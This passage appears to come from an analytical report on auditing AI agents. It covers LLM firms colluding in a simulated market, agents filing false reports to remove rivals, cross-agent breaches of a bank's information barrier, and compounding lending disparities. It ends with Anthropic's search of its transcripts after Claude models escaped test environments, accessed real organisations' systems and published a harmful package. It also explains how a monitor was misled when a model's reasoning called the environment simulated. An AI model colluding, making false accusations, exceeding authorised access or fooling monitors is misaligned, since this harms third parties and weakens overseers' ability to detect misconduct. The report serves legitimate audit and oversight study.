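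Both firms used the same model in three of the six model configurations and different models in the other three. Each configuration had 15 runs per condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition. The table shows the mean tier.

| Models | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional | Fall from ungoverned to institutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 | 0.86 |
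| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 | 1.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 | 1.20 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| **All runs** | **3.10** | **3.02** | **1.82** | **1.28** |

Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs (45) in the ungoverned condition, 44.4 per cent with the written prohibition, and 5.6 per cent (5) in the institutional condition. The prohibition seemed to help Grok-4 Fast, but GPT-5 Mini's mean tier was higher with it.

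Runs of the same configuration resemble each other, so treating all 90 as independent would overstate the certainty. The researchers therefore also treated each of the six configurations as a single unit, and all six improved under penalties. If penalties made no difference, all six would change in the same direction by chance about once in 32 times.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fines, because firms in the institutional condition also received updates every round on their own standing and their rival's, with advice on how to recover. A condition with the same updates and advice but no fines would have shown how much the information contributed.

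### The detector and the outcome measure overlap

The Oracle uses the HHI and the CV to detect collusion, and the researchers used the same two measures to test whether collusion had fallen. The notices also told firms to avoid the patterns these measures capture. The experiment therefore shows that firms moved away from the patterns that triggered penalties, but it is weaker evidence that customers got a better deal.

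Firms can keep prices high without dividing the market. Suppose each makes 30 units of A and 30 of B. Total output is the same as under complete division, both products still cost $70, and each firm earns $1,500, more than it would earn by competing. But the HHI is 0.5 and the CV is 0, both below their competitive levels, so this arrangement falls in Tier 0. The Oracle might still notice that the firms' quantities were unusually similar, but the tier would not reflect it. No run in any condition ended in Tier 0, though the tiers cannot show whether some firms moved towards this kind of arrangement.

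The results don't include prices or total output, which would have been a more independent test. Total profit was 16 per cent lower in the institutional condition than in the ungoverned one. This is consistent with more competition, but the fines were also deducted from profits, so they account for part of the difference.

The researchers acknowledge that agents may also learn to satisfy the fixed thresholds without competing. One condition for recovery is an HHI of at most 0.65. With the costs above, a market in which one firm has 77 per cent of a product's sales would meet it, although the outcome measure would still class that market as moderately collusive. The researchers chose penalty settings that led to fewer severe tiers in pilot runs, then fixed them and collected new runs for the results. The new runs guard against reporting a lucky pilot, but the settings were still chosen to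 do well on the measure used to judge them.

Real markets may also be less prone to collusion than this one. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model agents raised prices 22 per cent above competitive levels when they were alike. The increase fell to 10 per cent when they differed in patience and 7 per cent when they had unequal access to data. Adding competitors broke up the collusion, but giving the agents models of different sizes did not. The two-firm experiment therefore gives little indication of how much collusion an auditor would find, or how well the penalties would work, in a larger and more varied market.

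### When agents report one another

The Oracle could check every firm in every round because there were only two firms and all their actions were numbers. Reading everything that agents post on a large social network would take much more work. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (July 2026), Ye and Steinhardt tried letting agents report one another's violations.

The study used three simulated environments. In one, agents advertised products on social media and competed for users' votes. In another, chatbots competed to give the preferred answer to a request. In the third, fishers shared a lake whose fish stock could collapse. The rules came from real documents, such as Meta's advertising standards and a United Nations code for fisheries. The only penalty was removal, and a removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the simulation, which lasted up to 15 rounds.

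Half of the agents were meant to be good and half bad. The researchers made some of the bad agents by training a model on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the environments. They made others with prompts that ranged from telling an agent to win at all costs to telling it outright to misuse reports.

In the simplest design, any report removed the agent it named. The bad agents with the unrelated training filed many false reports in the social media and chatbot environments, although nobody had taught them to, and good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing environment, the same kind of agent mostly reported real violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that self-interest explains the difference, because an advertiser benefits from removing any competitor, while a fisher gains most by removing those who overfish. Bad agents prompted to win at all costs were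 less selective, and their false reports removed most of the fishers, which ended the fishing simulation within three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt then tested four designs in which a small language model (600 million parameters) verified reports. The model read the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason.

- **Checked:** the system removes the accused agent only if the model confirms a violation.
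- **Backfire:** it also removes the reporter if the model rejects the report.
- **RepVote:** each agent has a reputation based on its past reports, and the model checks an accused agent only once the reputations of its accusers add up to at least 2/3.
- **EscRepVote:** this works like RepVote, but each additional rejected report costs more reputation than the last.

If the model has confirmed $v$ of an agent's reports and rejected $f$, its reputation is

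$$\rho_{\text{RepVote}} = \frac{2+v}{3+v+f}, \qquad \rho_{\text{EscRepVote}} = \frac{2+v}{3+v+k(1+2+\cdots+f)}$$

where $k$ sets the severity. Every agent starts at 2/3, so a new agent's report is enough to trigger a check. After three rejected reports and no confirmed ones, its reputation falls to 0.33 under RepVote. Under EscRepVote with $k = 3$ it falls to 0.10, and its reports carry almost no weight. The steeper penalty makes it harder for an agent to offset false reports with a few accurate ones.

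The scores below compare how quickly each design removed violating agents with how quickly it removed compliant ones. A score of 1 means that it did no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. (This is a different scale from the AUC used for auditor agents, which cannot exceed 1.)

| Design | Social media: unrelated training | Chatbots: unrelated training | Fishing: unrelated training | Social media: told to misuse reports | Chatbots: told to misuse reports | Fishing: told to misuse reports |
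|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Backfire worked best against agents that had been told to misuse reports, because they filed so many false ones that they soon got themselves removed. But it did worse than chance among chatbots with the unrelated training, since it also removed good agents for honest mistakes. EscRepVote was first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent that Ye and Steinhardt tested. An organisation that doesn't know what kind of misuse to expect would probably do best with EscRepVote.

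None of the designs eliminates false accusations. The small model can confirm a false report, and it can also reject an accurate one, which damages an honest reporter's reputation. The number of false reports is also uncertain. A larger model, gpt-5-mini, decided which agents had really broken a rule, and it flagged fewer violations than a more expensive judge did, so some reports counted as false may have been right. Because gpt-5-mini could read the agents' reasoning while the small model saw only their actions, gpt-5-mini may also have flagged violations that the small model had no way to detect.

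The study measured which agents the system removed, so it provides evidence about how to choose whom to penalise. It did not measure whether the threat of removal made the remaining agents behave better.

### AgentCity: leaving the verdict to people

Programs decide the penalties in both experiments, but *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a proposal from April, gives the final decision to people. It is designed for agents that have different owners and work together over the internet, where no single company can inspect everything or impose rules on everyone.

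Agents propose and vote on the rules for a task. The system turns the result into smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), and other software carries out the task within them. An earlier paper on the same design, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), describes the human role as "reactive" and the agents' law-making as "pro-active".

Before anyone assesses a task, the agent must submit a hash of its whole log. The hash makes later changes to the log detectable, but it doesn't ensure that the log is complete, which Ruan and Zhang assume.

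A case can start in three ways. A program may notice that an agent's behaviour has departed from its usual pattern, votes may be so similar that they suggest coordination, or a person may find a problem in the log. A panel of at least five people reviews the evidence and can order a sanction. The agent's owner bears the cost, through lost reputation or the loss of money deposited in advance. This follows the principle that regulations bind the people whom agents represent. The deterrence condition is also similar to the one in the Cournot experiment:

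$$p \times \text{deposit} \times \text{share forfeited} > \text{profit from cheating}$$

where $p$ is the probability of detection.

AgentCity intervenes as events happen, as well as auditing them afterwards. Its software can freeze a suspicious task immediately, reject a proposed rule that conflicts with the system's constitution, and block outputs that fail a check. The panel then decides whether to lift a freeze. If the panel is compromised and most of the agents are hostile, the design has no remaining defence.

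So far, Ruan and Zhang have only run pilots with five agents and mock contracts. The pilots suggested that the planned experiment was feasible and that its forms of governance would produce measurable differences. The main experiment would have 200 agents, 200 rounds and 40 runs, and another would test up to 1,000 agents. Ruan and Zhang say the work is still in progress and describe all their claims as hypotheses, although their discussion also refers to what "our results suggest".

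Even in the full experiment, a program with fixed decision rules would stand in for the human panel. The experiment could show whether cases reach the panel and whether sanctions change what agents do, but not whether five people could understand the logs of hundreds of agents, agree on what happened and decide in time.

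## Lending and trading: violations that no single agent commits

In the simulated market, one program had access to both firms' output every round. Inside a bank, though, the actions that together break a rule may be recorded in different agents' logs, and each action may be allowed on its own. Other rules apply to the overall pattern of thousands of decisions, so no single decision breaks them.

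### Crossing an information barrier

Banks that advise companies on deals have to keep confidential information about those deals from their traders, a separation called an information barrier. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe how two AI agents could cross one. An advisory agent reads restricted data on a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, both of which it is allowed to do. The trading agent's reply may contain information related to the deal, which the advisory agent then holds alongside the restricted data. Together the agents have crossed the barrier, although neither broke a rule individually.

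Ordinary access control would miss this, because it considers only which agent is acting and what type of action it wants to take. Kaptein and colleagues therefore write a rule as a function with four inputs:

$$\pi(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \to [0,1]$$

Here $A$ is the agent, $P_i$ is its path so far (the first $i$ steps of its trajectory), $s^*$ is the action it proposes to take next, and $\Sigma$ is the shared state of the organisation, which includes what other agents have done. The result is the probability that the action would violate the rule. For the information barrier, it is always 0 or 1:

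$$\pi_{\text{barrier}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Sigma \text{ shows that } A \text{ read data from one side and } s^* \text{ involves the other} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The advisory agent's delegation scores 1. The same delegation would have scored 0 before the agent opened the deal data.

Kaptein and colleagues designed the function to run before each action and regard checking stored logs as a fallback. But an auditor can apply it to a log by taking each recorded action in turn as $s^*$ and reconstructing $\Sigma$ as it stood at that moment. This means joining several records. (The times are fictional.)

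| Record | What it shows in the example |
|---|---|
| Data access log | The advisory agent read the deal data at 09:14 |
| Barrier register | The deal data belongs to the advisory side and the trading agent to the other, and the barrier was in force that day |
| Delegation record | The advisory agent passed a task to the trading agent at 09:31 |
| Trading agent's log | The trading agent read certain data and replied at 09:33 |

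The auditor can apply the rule with the first three records but needs the fourth to find out whether any information crossed the barrier. If the advisory agent had only asked whether the exchange was open on Friday, the rule would still return 1. The auditor would then report that the agents made contact across the barrier, and the bank's policy would have to specify whether contact alone is a breach.

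The join can fail for ordinary reasons. If the access log records only a service account that several agents share, the auditor can't tell which of them read the deal data. If two systems' clocks differ by 20 minutes, the auditor can't be sure that the agent read the data before the delegation.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) reports a similar failure from a real deployment, in which agents checked the identities of people applying for consumer credit. The logs contained the agents' tool calls, but nobody could trace the calls to the applications they concerned. Internal audit found the problem, which simulated attacks had not revealed. Guda and colleagues concluded that the main evidence should be the messages between agents, because a log of each model's calls doesn't show what each agent contributed to a decision.

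Some rules about sequences produce a score instead of a verdict. In one of Kaptein and colleagues' examples, an external email scores

$$\frac{\text{highest sensitivity level the agent has accessed}}{\text{highest level on the scale}}$$

so an agent that has read level-3 data on a five-level scale scores 0.6 for any email it sends outside the organisation. This may be a sensible reason to pause the email. It does not tell an auditor whether the email contained the sensitive data, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested such scores against actual violation rates.

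The paper also leaves open what an agent should inherit from the agents it delegates to. If the trading agent passes the task to a third agent, the record needs to link any barrier that the third agent touched to the agents above it in the chain. A script that an agent writes and runs may appear as a single step, which hides any data the script read. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and two of its three authors work at Kyvvu, a company that develops a policy engine of this kind.

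### When every local check passes

An auditor can still trace a breach of the barrier rule to one action, the delegation that completed it. A breach of a rule about lending outcomes may have no such action. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), researchers at the Spanish bank Santander, argue in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* that a bank can check every agent separately, find no violation, and still treat a group of customers unacceptably.

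They prove their point with a counterexample. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has thinner credit files, so the bank's estimates for that group are less certain. Each agent lowers its estimate to allow for the uncertainty:

$$\hat{r} = \mu - \lambda s_g + \epsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the estimated creditworthiness, $s_g$ is the uncertainty for group $g$, $\lambda$ is how cautious the agent is, and $\epsilon$ is random error. The agent approves the loan if $\hat{r}$ reaches a threshold.

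Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.3, the uncertainty is 0.30 for one group and 0.65 for the other, and the threshold is 0.50. Without the random error, two applicants with an estimate of 0.60, one from each group, score 0.51 and 0.405, and only the first gets a loan. The local check tests whether applicants with the same final score get the same decision. They always do, so every agent passes, even though the two groups have different approval rates.

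The result is narrower than the paper's title implies. The counterexample works with a single agent, so it shows that a weak check can miss unequal outcomes, not that combining agents creates them. Comparing each agent's approval rates by group would have exposed the problem. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues themselves call the result modest, and they attribute the disparity to differences in measurement quality and to a signal that all the agents share.

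They then ran 20 simulations of 200 such agents, each lasting 400 steps. A shared signal about losses made the agents more cautious over time. The gap in approval rates between the two groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, though no agent ever failed the local check. In a second condition, a monitor compared the two groups' approval rates across all agents. Whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, the monitor reduced the authority of a tenth of the agents and applied a correction proportional to the excess. This held the gap at 5.2 points.

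The simulation illustrates how such a gap could develop, but provides little evidence of how large it would be at a real bank. The data are synthetic, the agents are formulas, not language models, and almost every update raises an agent's caution, so the gap was bound to grow. The monitor could also read the true gap without error or delay, which no bank can do.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues list six ways acceptable parts can form an unacceptable whole. The list is useful to an auditor because each one leaves traces in a different place.

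| Type of failure | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Unequal approval rates | Results by group across all decisions |
| Interaction | Collusion between agents | Prices, timing and trajectories |
| Shared environment | Many agents react to the same signal | Correlated changes in what agents do |
| Information between agents | A leak through shared memory | Messages, memory and shared files |
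| Permissions | Valid permissions that combine into a forbidden chain | Delegations and escalations |
| Accountability | A result that nobody owns | Missing links in the assignment of responsibility |

### Two stages at 85 per cent

Checking approval rates at each agent still isn't enough when applicants have to pass several of them. Suppose one agent checks applicants' identities and a second decides on the loan. Both compare favourably with a screening threshold of four-fifths, under which group B's pass rate should be at least 80 per cent of group A's. (The bank and its figures are invented.)

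| | Group A | Group B | B's rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Passed the identity check | 800 (80%) | 680 (68%) | 85% |
| Of those, approved for a loan | 400 (50%) | 289 (42.5%) | 85% |
| Approved overall | 40% | 28.9% | 72% |

The ratios multiply:

$$0.85 \times 0.85 = 0.7225$$

Each stage is above the threshold, but the whole process is below it. If $n$ stages have the same ratio, that ratio must be at least $0.8^{1/n}$ to keep the whole process at or above 80 per cent. This is about 89 per cent for two stages, 93 per cent for three and 96 per cent for five.

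The calculation assumes that every applicant has to pass both stages, that everyone who passes the first goes on to the second, and that both agents' records put the same people in the same groups. The two decisions need not be independent, because the second rate covers only people who passed the first stage. If the bank had tested the second agent on all 2,000 applicants, multiplying the rates could give the wrong answer.

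One stage can also offset another. If B's rate is 75 per cent of A's at the first stage and 110 per cent at the second, the overall ratio is 82.5 per cent. The first stage fails the screen but the whole process passes, so the bank's policy has to specify whether the threshold applies to each stage, the whole process or both.

It also has to specify the measure. The Santander simulation limited the difference between approval rates to 5 percentage points, while the four-fifths threshold requires their ratio to be at least 80 per cent. If a bank approves 5 per cent of group A and 3.6 per cent of group B, the difference of 1.4 points is within the first limit, but the ratio of 72 per cent fails the second. With approval rates of 98 and 90 per cent, the difference of 8 points exceeds the first limit, but the ratio of 92 per cent meets the second.

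### What the threshold means in law

The four-fifths threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. A ratio below 80 per cent is generally evidence of adverse impact, but it does not prove illegal discrimination, because an employer can still show that its selection procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The guidelines cover employment, so a bank that applies the threshold to loans is using it as a screening tool.

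Even in employment, the threshold may soon lose its official status. On 16 October 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sent the White House a rule for review that would rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The EEOC's version of the guidelines remains in effect for private employers until the new rule takes effect. Even then, employers could still face claims of *disparate impact*, meaning that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group, because the Civil Rights Act itself creates this liability. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government, considers the EEOC's current reading of that act unconstitutional, but its opinion is not a court ruling.

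Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has no longer recognised disparate impact. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, writing in September, still cite the act and the regulation as a reason to examine discriminatory effects. Fair-lending groups are challenging the change in court. The plaintiffs in the first case did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and the parties will be filing arguments until January 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*, 2026). A second lawsuit followed on 29 October, and by 12 November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had asked the judge in the first case to uphold its rule (Perera, *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*, 2026).

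Disparate-impact claims over many home loans remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, and the CFPB's change does not affect state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, but Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association sued to block it in September.

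A ratio of 72 per cent therefore has different consequences for a mortgage and an unsecured personal loan, and for applicants in different states. An audit of all of 2026 would also have to separate credit decisions before 21 July from later ones. If the bank's own policy requires a ratio of at least 80 per cent, the auditor can report a breach of that policy without deciding whether the bank broke the law.

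### Finding the pattern in completed decisions

Retrospective audits are well suited to rules about outcomes because the evidence consists of many completed decisions. A system that checks each decision in advance could keep a running total, but early totals are unreliable, and the system could not determine from a low ratio which applicant to approve.

**Small samples** make the ratio unstable. With 50 applicants in each group, the bank might approve 20 from group A and 14 from group B, a ratio of 70 per cent. Two more approvals for B would raise it to 80 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the 70 per cent ratio runs from about 40 to 122 per cent, so the groups might really have equal chances. Even with 1,000 applicants in each group, the interval around a ratio of 72 per cent runs from about 64 to 82 per cent. That is strong evidence of unequal chances, but it doesn't rule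 out a true ratio slightly above the threshold.

If the rule limits the ratio among loans decided in a given quarter, a complete record shows whether the agents complied, with no sampling error. If the auditor wants to know whether the agents tend to disadvantage group B, the quarter's decisions are only a sample of what they might do, so sampling error matters.

**Missing data on protected groups** can hide a disparity. A bank that doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity may try to infer it from names and addresses. If it puts 20 per cent of each group in the other group by mistake, regardless of who got a loan, the measured approval rates become

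$$0.8 \times 40 + 0.2 \times 28.9 = 37.8\%, \qquad 0.8 \times 28.9 + 0.2 \times 40 = 31.1\%.$$

The ratio rises from 72 to 82 per cent, and the process appears to pass. In employment, data for analysing selection by race, sex and ethnicity may become scarcer. National Law Review reports that a separate EEOC proposal would end the duty to keep it.

Separate logs can have the same effect. The loan agent's log contains only people who passed the identity check, so the ratio calculated from it is 85 per cent. To find the 72 per cent, the auditor needs the first agent's refusals, a shared identifier for each applicant, and the group labels. Without the refusals, the auditor cannot tell whether the agents complied with a rule about the whole process.

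An auditor who doesn't know what to look for could start by comparing the observed mix of decisions with the expected one. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose the measure

$$M_2 = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{JS}}(P_{\text{observed}}, P_{\text{expected}})}{\log 2}$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. $M_2$ is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. In a simulation, it gave a median warning of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted prohibited actions. But the simulated agents always changed their mix of harmless actions first, which gave $M_2$ something to detect early.

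The categories also determine what $M_2$ can reveal. Suppose the bank expected 689 approvals and 1,311 refusals, and got exactly that. If the only categories are "approved" and "refused", $M_2$ is 1 whether the approvals were split evenly between the groups or all went to group A.

### Who answers for the combined result

When the auditor reports the 72 per cent, each team can correctly reply that its own agent was at 85 per cent. If either team removed its own disparity, the overall ratio would rise to 85 per cent, so the figures give no basis for holding one team responsible over the other. The bank has to decide in advance who is responsible for the combined result.

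De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues divide duties according to what banks call the three lines of defence. The last column shows how this division applies to the two-stage loan process.

| Who | Duty | In the loan process |
|---|---|---|
| First line: the teams that run the agents | Own the agents, their authority and the outcomes for customers | Measure the combined ratio and correct the process |
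| Second line: risk control and compliance | Set risk policy, challenge the measurements and oversee interventions | Choose the threshold and question how the first line calculates the ratio |
| Third line: internal audit | Independently test whether the controls are well designed and work | Check that someone measured the combined ratio and acted on it |
| Board and senior management | Remain accountable for the risks the bank accepts | Approve the policy on disparities |

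Internal audit does not run the monitor or change the agents' rules, because it would then be auditing its own work. The proposal is less clear about the other lines. The first line is responsible for customer outcomes, but the chief risk officer or a risk committee is accountable for monitoring those outcomes across all agents. Both the business and risk control are accountable for stopping agents that cause harm. A bank that copied this division of duties without making one person responsible for the combined ratio could end up with the same dispute.

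US law requires a lender to tell applicants the specific main reasons it refused them, and Guda and colleagues point out that the 2026 changes left this duty in place. If one agent retrieves documents, another interprets them and a third decides, the third agent's score may not show which document mattered. The bank then can't give an accurate reason, even if it has named someone to answer for the decision.

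Both proposals also cover only a single organisation. If an outside supplier runs the identity check, the bank cannot assign duties to the supplier's staff or assume that it will see the supplier's logs. The bank's contract would have to require the supplier to give the auditor a record of its refusals, with identifiers that match the bank's own, and specify who must act when both stages pass but the combined ratio fails.

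## Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also had a problem that began with an outside supplier. The supplier, Irregular, builds environments for testing how well AI models can hack. In these tests, a model has to break into a computer on what should be a closed network and retrieve hidden text. In 2026, a misconfiguration left some of the environments open to the internet, and in seven test runs Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic found out only when it later searched its stored transcripts (its term for trajectories).

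### The July review

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic suspended its hacking tests and began searching its own transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July, the company had found three incidents in six runs. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked one organisation in four runs. Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model had each gained access to a different organisation in one run.

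The prompts instructed the models to break into a target and did not limit where they could look, so an auditor who checked the runs only against the prompts might have found no violation. But the access was unauthorised because the organisations had not given permission.

### Why the review missed a run from January

On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to another organisation's systems in January. To work quickly in its July review, Anthropic had used an "agentic search", which generally means that an AI agent decides where to look. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and then discovered the incident in them.

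The failure therefore resulted from incompleteness, as with the four refunds missing from the retailer's logs. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that a reviewer read the January run and wrongly passed it.

A list of all the tests run in Irregular's environments would probably have prevented the mistake. The January run, like the other incidents, took place in one of that supplier's environments, so it would have been on the list. Anthropic could also have checked its own records against the supplier's.

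The run also contained a warning sign that a simple program could have detected. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the testing software prevented it from stopping. Repeated failed attempts to stop don't prove a model broke a rule, but they are a good reason to read the transcript.

### A cheap scan followed by a closer review

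After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as it had searched in July. The wider search covered all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. It also covered training environments, logs of subagents (agents that carry out parts of another agent's task) and many evaluations unrelated to hacking.

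The first stage scanned every transcript for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million, or about 1.9 per cent. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Anthropic already knew about all four incidents before it began the search, which it ran to check whether there were more. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the mistaken impression that the search was needed to find the four.

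The two-stage design saves a lot of work, because having Claude review everything would have meant reading 52 times as many transcripts. The drawback is that an incident has to get through three steps before anyone hears about it:

$$P(\text{found}) = P(\text{in the pool}) \times P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{in the pool}) \times P(\text{recognised} \mid \text{flagged})$$

If each step succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the search would find only 73 per cent of incidents. Improving Claude's review would help with the last step but could not recover transcripts the first stage had not flagged.

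The July review missed the January run because it was not in the pool. The September pool was much larger but still incomplete. It included "many" evaluations unrelated to hacking, which implies that it left some out. Anthropic's account also excludes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August after its own tests of Mythos 5. Either the transcripts from those tests were outside the pool or Anthropic did not count the incident.

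The second step depends on what the scan looks for. A model that misused a system inside Anthropic's network might leave no public address in its transcript, so the scan could miss it. The search therefore provides evidence about unauthorised access over the internet but very little about other violations.

At the third step, Claude had to distinguish harmful access from ordinary mentions of websites. Even if it had wrongly escalated only one flagged transcript in 1,000, people would have had 9,200 false alarms to examine. Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts Claude escalated, how many of those were read by a person, or what it counted as "similar severity". The result therefore doesn't show how many less serious cases there were.

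### How many incidents could it have missed?

It is tempting to treat the four rediscovered incidents as a test that the search passed. Suppose it detects a proportion $d$ of the incidents in its pool. If the four were independent test cases, the probability of finding all of them would be $d^4$. This is at least 5 per cent only if

$$d \ge 0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.47.$$

So even if the search found all four of four independent cases, that would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that it detects more than about 47 per cent of incidents. The search would have to find 59 out of 59 to show, with the same confidence, that it detects more than 95 per cent.

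The four incidents were also not independent tests of the search, because Anthropic knew about them when it designed it. Anyone building such a search would make sure it found the known cases. The incidents were also similar, since all four happened in hacking tests from one supplier. Finding them again shows that the search had no fault that would hide incidents of this kind, but it doesn't give a detection rate for unfamiliar ones.

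Another way to estimate missed cases is to compare two searches. If the first finds $n_1$ cases, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{3 \times 4}{3} = 4.$$

This suggests that the searches found every incident, but the formula assumes that they were independent and that every incident was equally easy to find. The second search was designed with knowledge of the first, and both may have missed incidents that were hard to spot, so the true total could be higher.

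Reading a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage rejected could not show that there were only four incidents either, though it could show that incidents are uncommon. If reviewers read 100,000 and found no incidents, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of incidents would be about 3 in 100,000. That would still allow for around 14,000 incidents among the rejected transcripts.

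A better test would be to plant incidents in the pool. One team could write or adapt 59 transcripts with different kinds of unauthorised access, and a second team could run the search without knowing what was in them. The result would depend on the quality of the planted cases, but it would measure detection on cases that the search's designers had not seen.

### Seven months before anyone noticed

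The time between a violation and the audit finding that establishes it is the detection delay. It varied widely between the incidents.

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | January | August | About seven months |
| Earliest of the three July incidents | April | 24 July | About three months |
| Mythos 5 | 18 July | 24 July | Six days |

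In the Mythos 5 incident, the model published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. Hakan (2026), in the journalist's newsletter *Edition 14*, used the registry's public log, an independent record, to date the package to 18 July and found that the registry had quarantined it within 18 minutes, much sooner than Anthropic acted. But the log did not show that an AI model was responsible, and Hakan also needed a tip from someone who had already guessed which package it was.

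In the January run, the early Opus 4.6 reached the internet by the same route that the internal research model later used. Without the long delay in reviewing that run, Anthropic could have closed the route before the later incident and checked the supplier's other environments.

Regular audits were unlikely to catch the problem. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare violations. A company that reviews a random 5 per cent of its runs has about a 30 per cent chance of selecting at least one of these seven.

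The affected organisations did not raise the alarm either. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three it then knew about, and it says neither had detected the activity. An audit triggered only by complaints would not have started. OpenAI's disclosure prompted this one, and without it the delays could have been much longer.

The Next Web points out that a company's duty to report an incident begins only once the company knows about it. A developer that rarely searches its records will have less to report than one that searches thoroughly, even if their models behave identically. The number of incidents a company discloses is therefore poor evidence of how safe its models are unless readers also know how thoroughly it searched.

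### Claude as an auditor of Claude

The second stage used a Claude model to judge what other Claude models had done, so the reviewer may share their weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that its models tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because much of their training takes place in simulations. Mythos 5 repeatedly made this assumption during its incident. A Claude reviewer with the same tendency might look at the same evidence and also wrongly conclude that the incident was simulated.

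A test of another monitor shows that the concern is realistic. Anthropic checks internal transcripts after the fact with a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8, and it ran this monitor on the three July incidents. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5's written reasoning described the environment as simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the prompts, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the actions.

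That seems like a good argument for hiding the reasoning from auditors, but the monitor flagged the internal research model's run only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it. An auditor could review each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and examine any run that either review flagged. This would probably produce more false alarms.

An agent writes its own reasoning, just as the document agent wrote its own log in the email case. An auditor can find useful admissions in the reasoning but shouldn't accept it as proof of innocence.

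A different experiment suggests that using the same model as agent and reviewer is only part of the problem. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its tool calls one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of them to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified the evidence as real after only 1 per cent of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence, but it read it differently in the middle of the task. Withholding the agent's running account from a reviewer may therefore matter as much as choosing a different model. An organisation could do both by giving only the evidence to a model from another developer.

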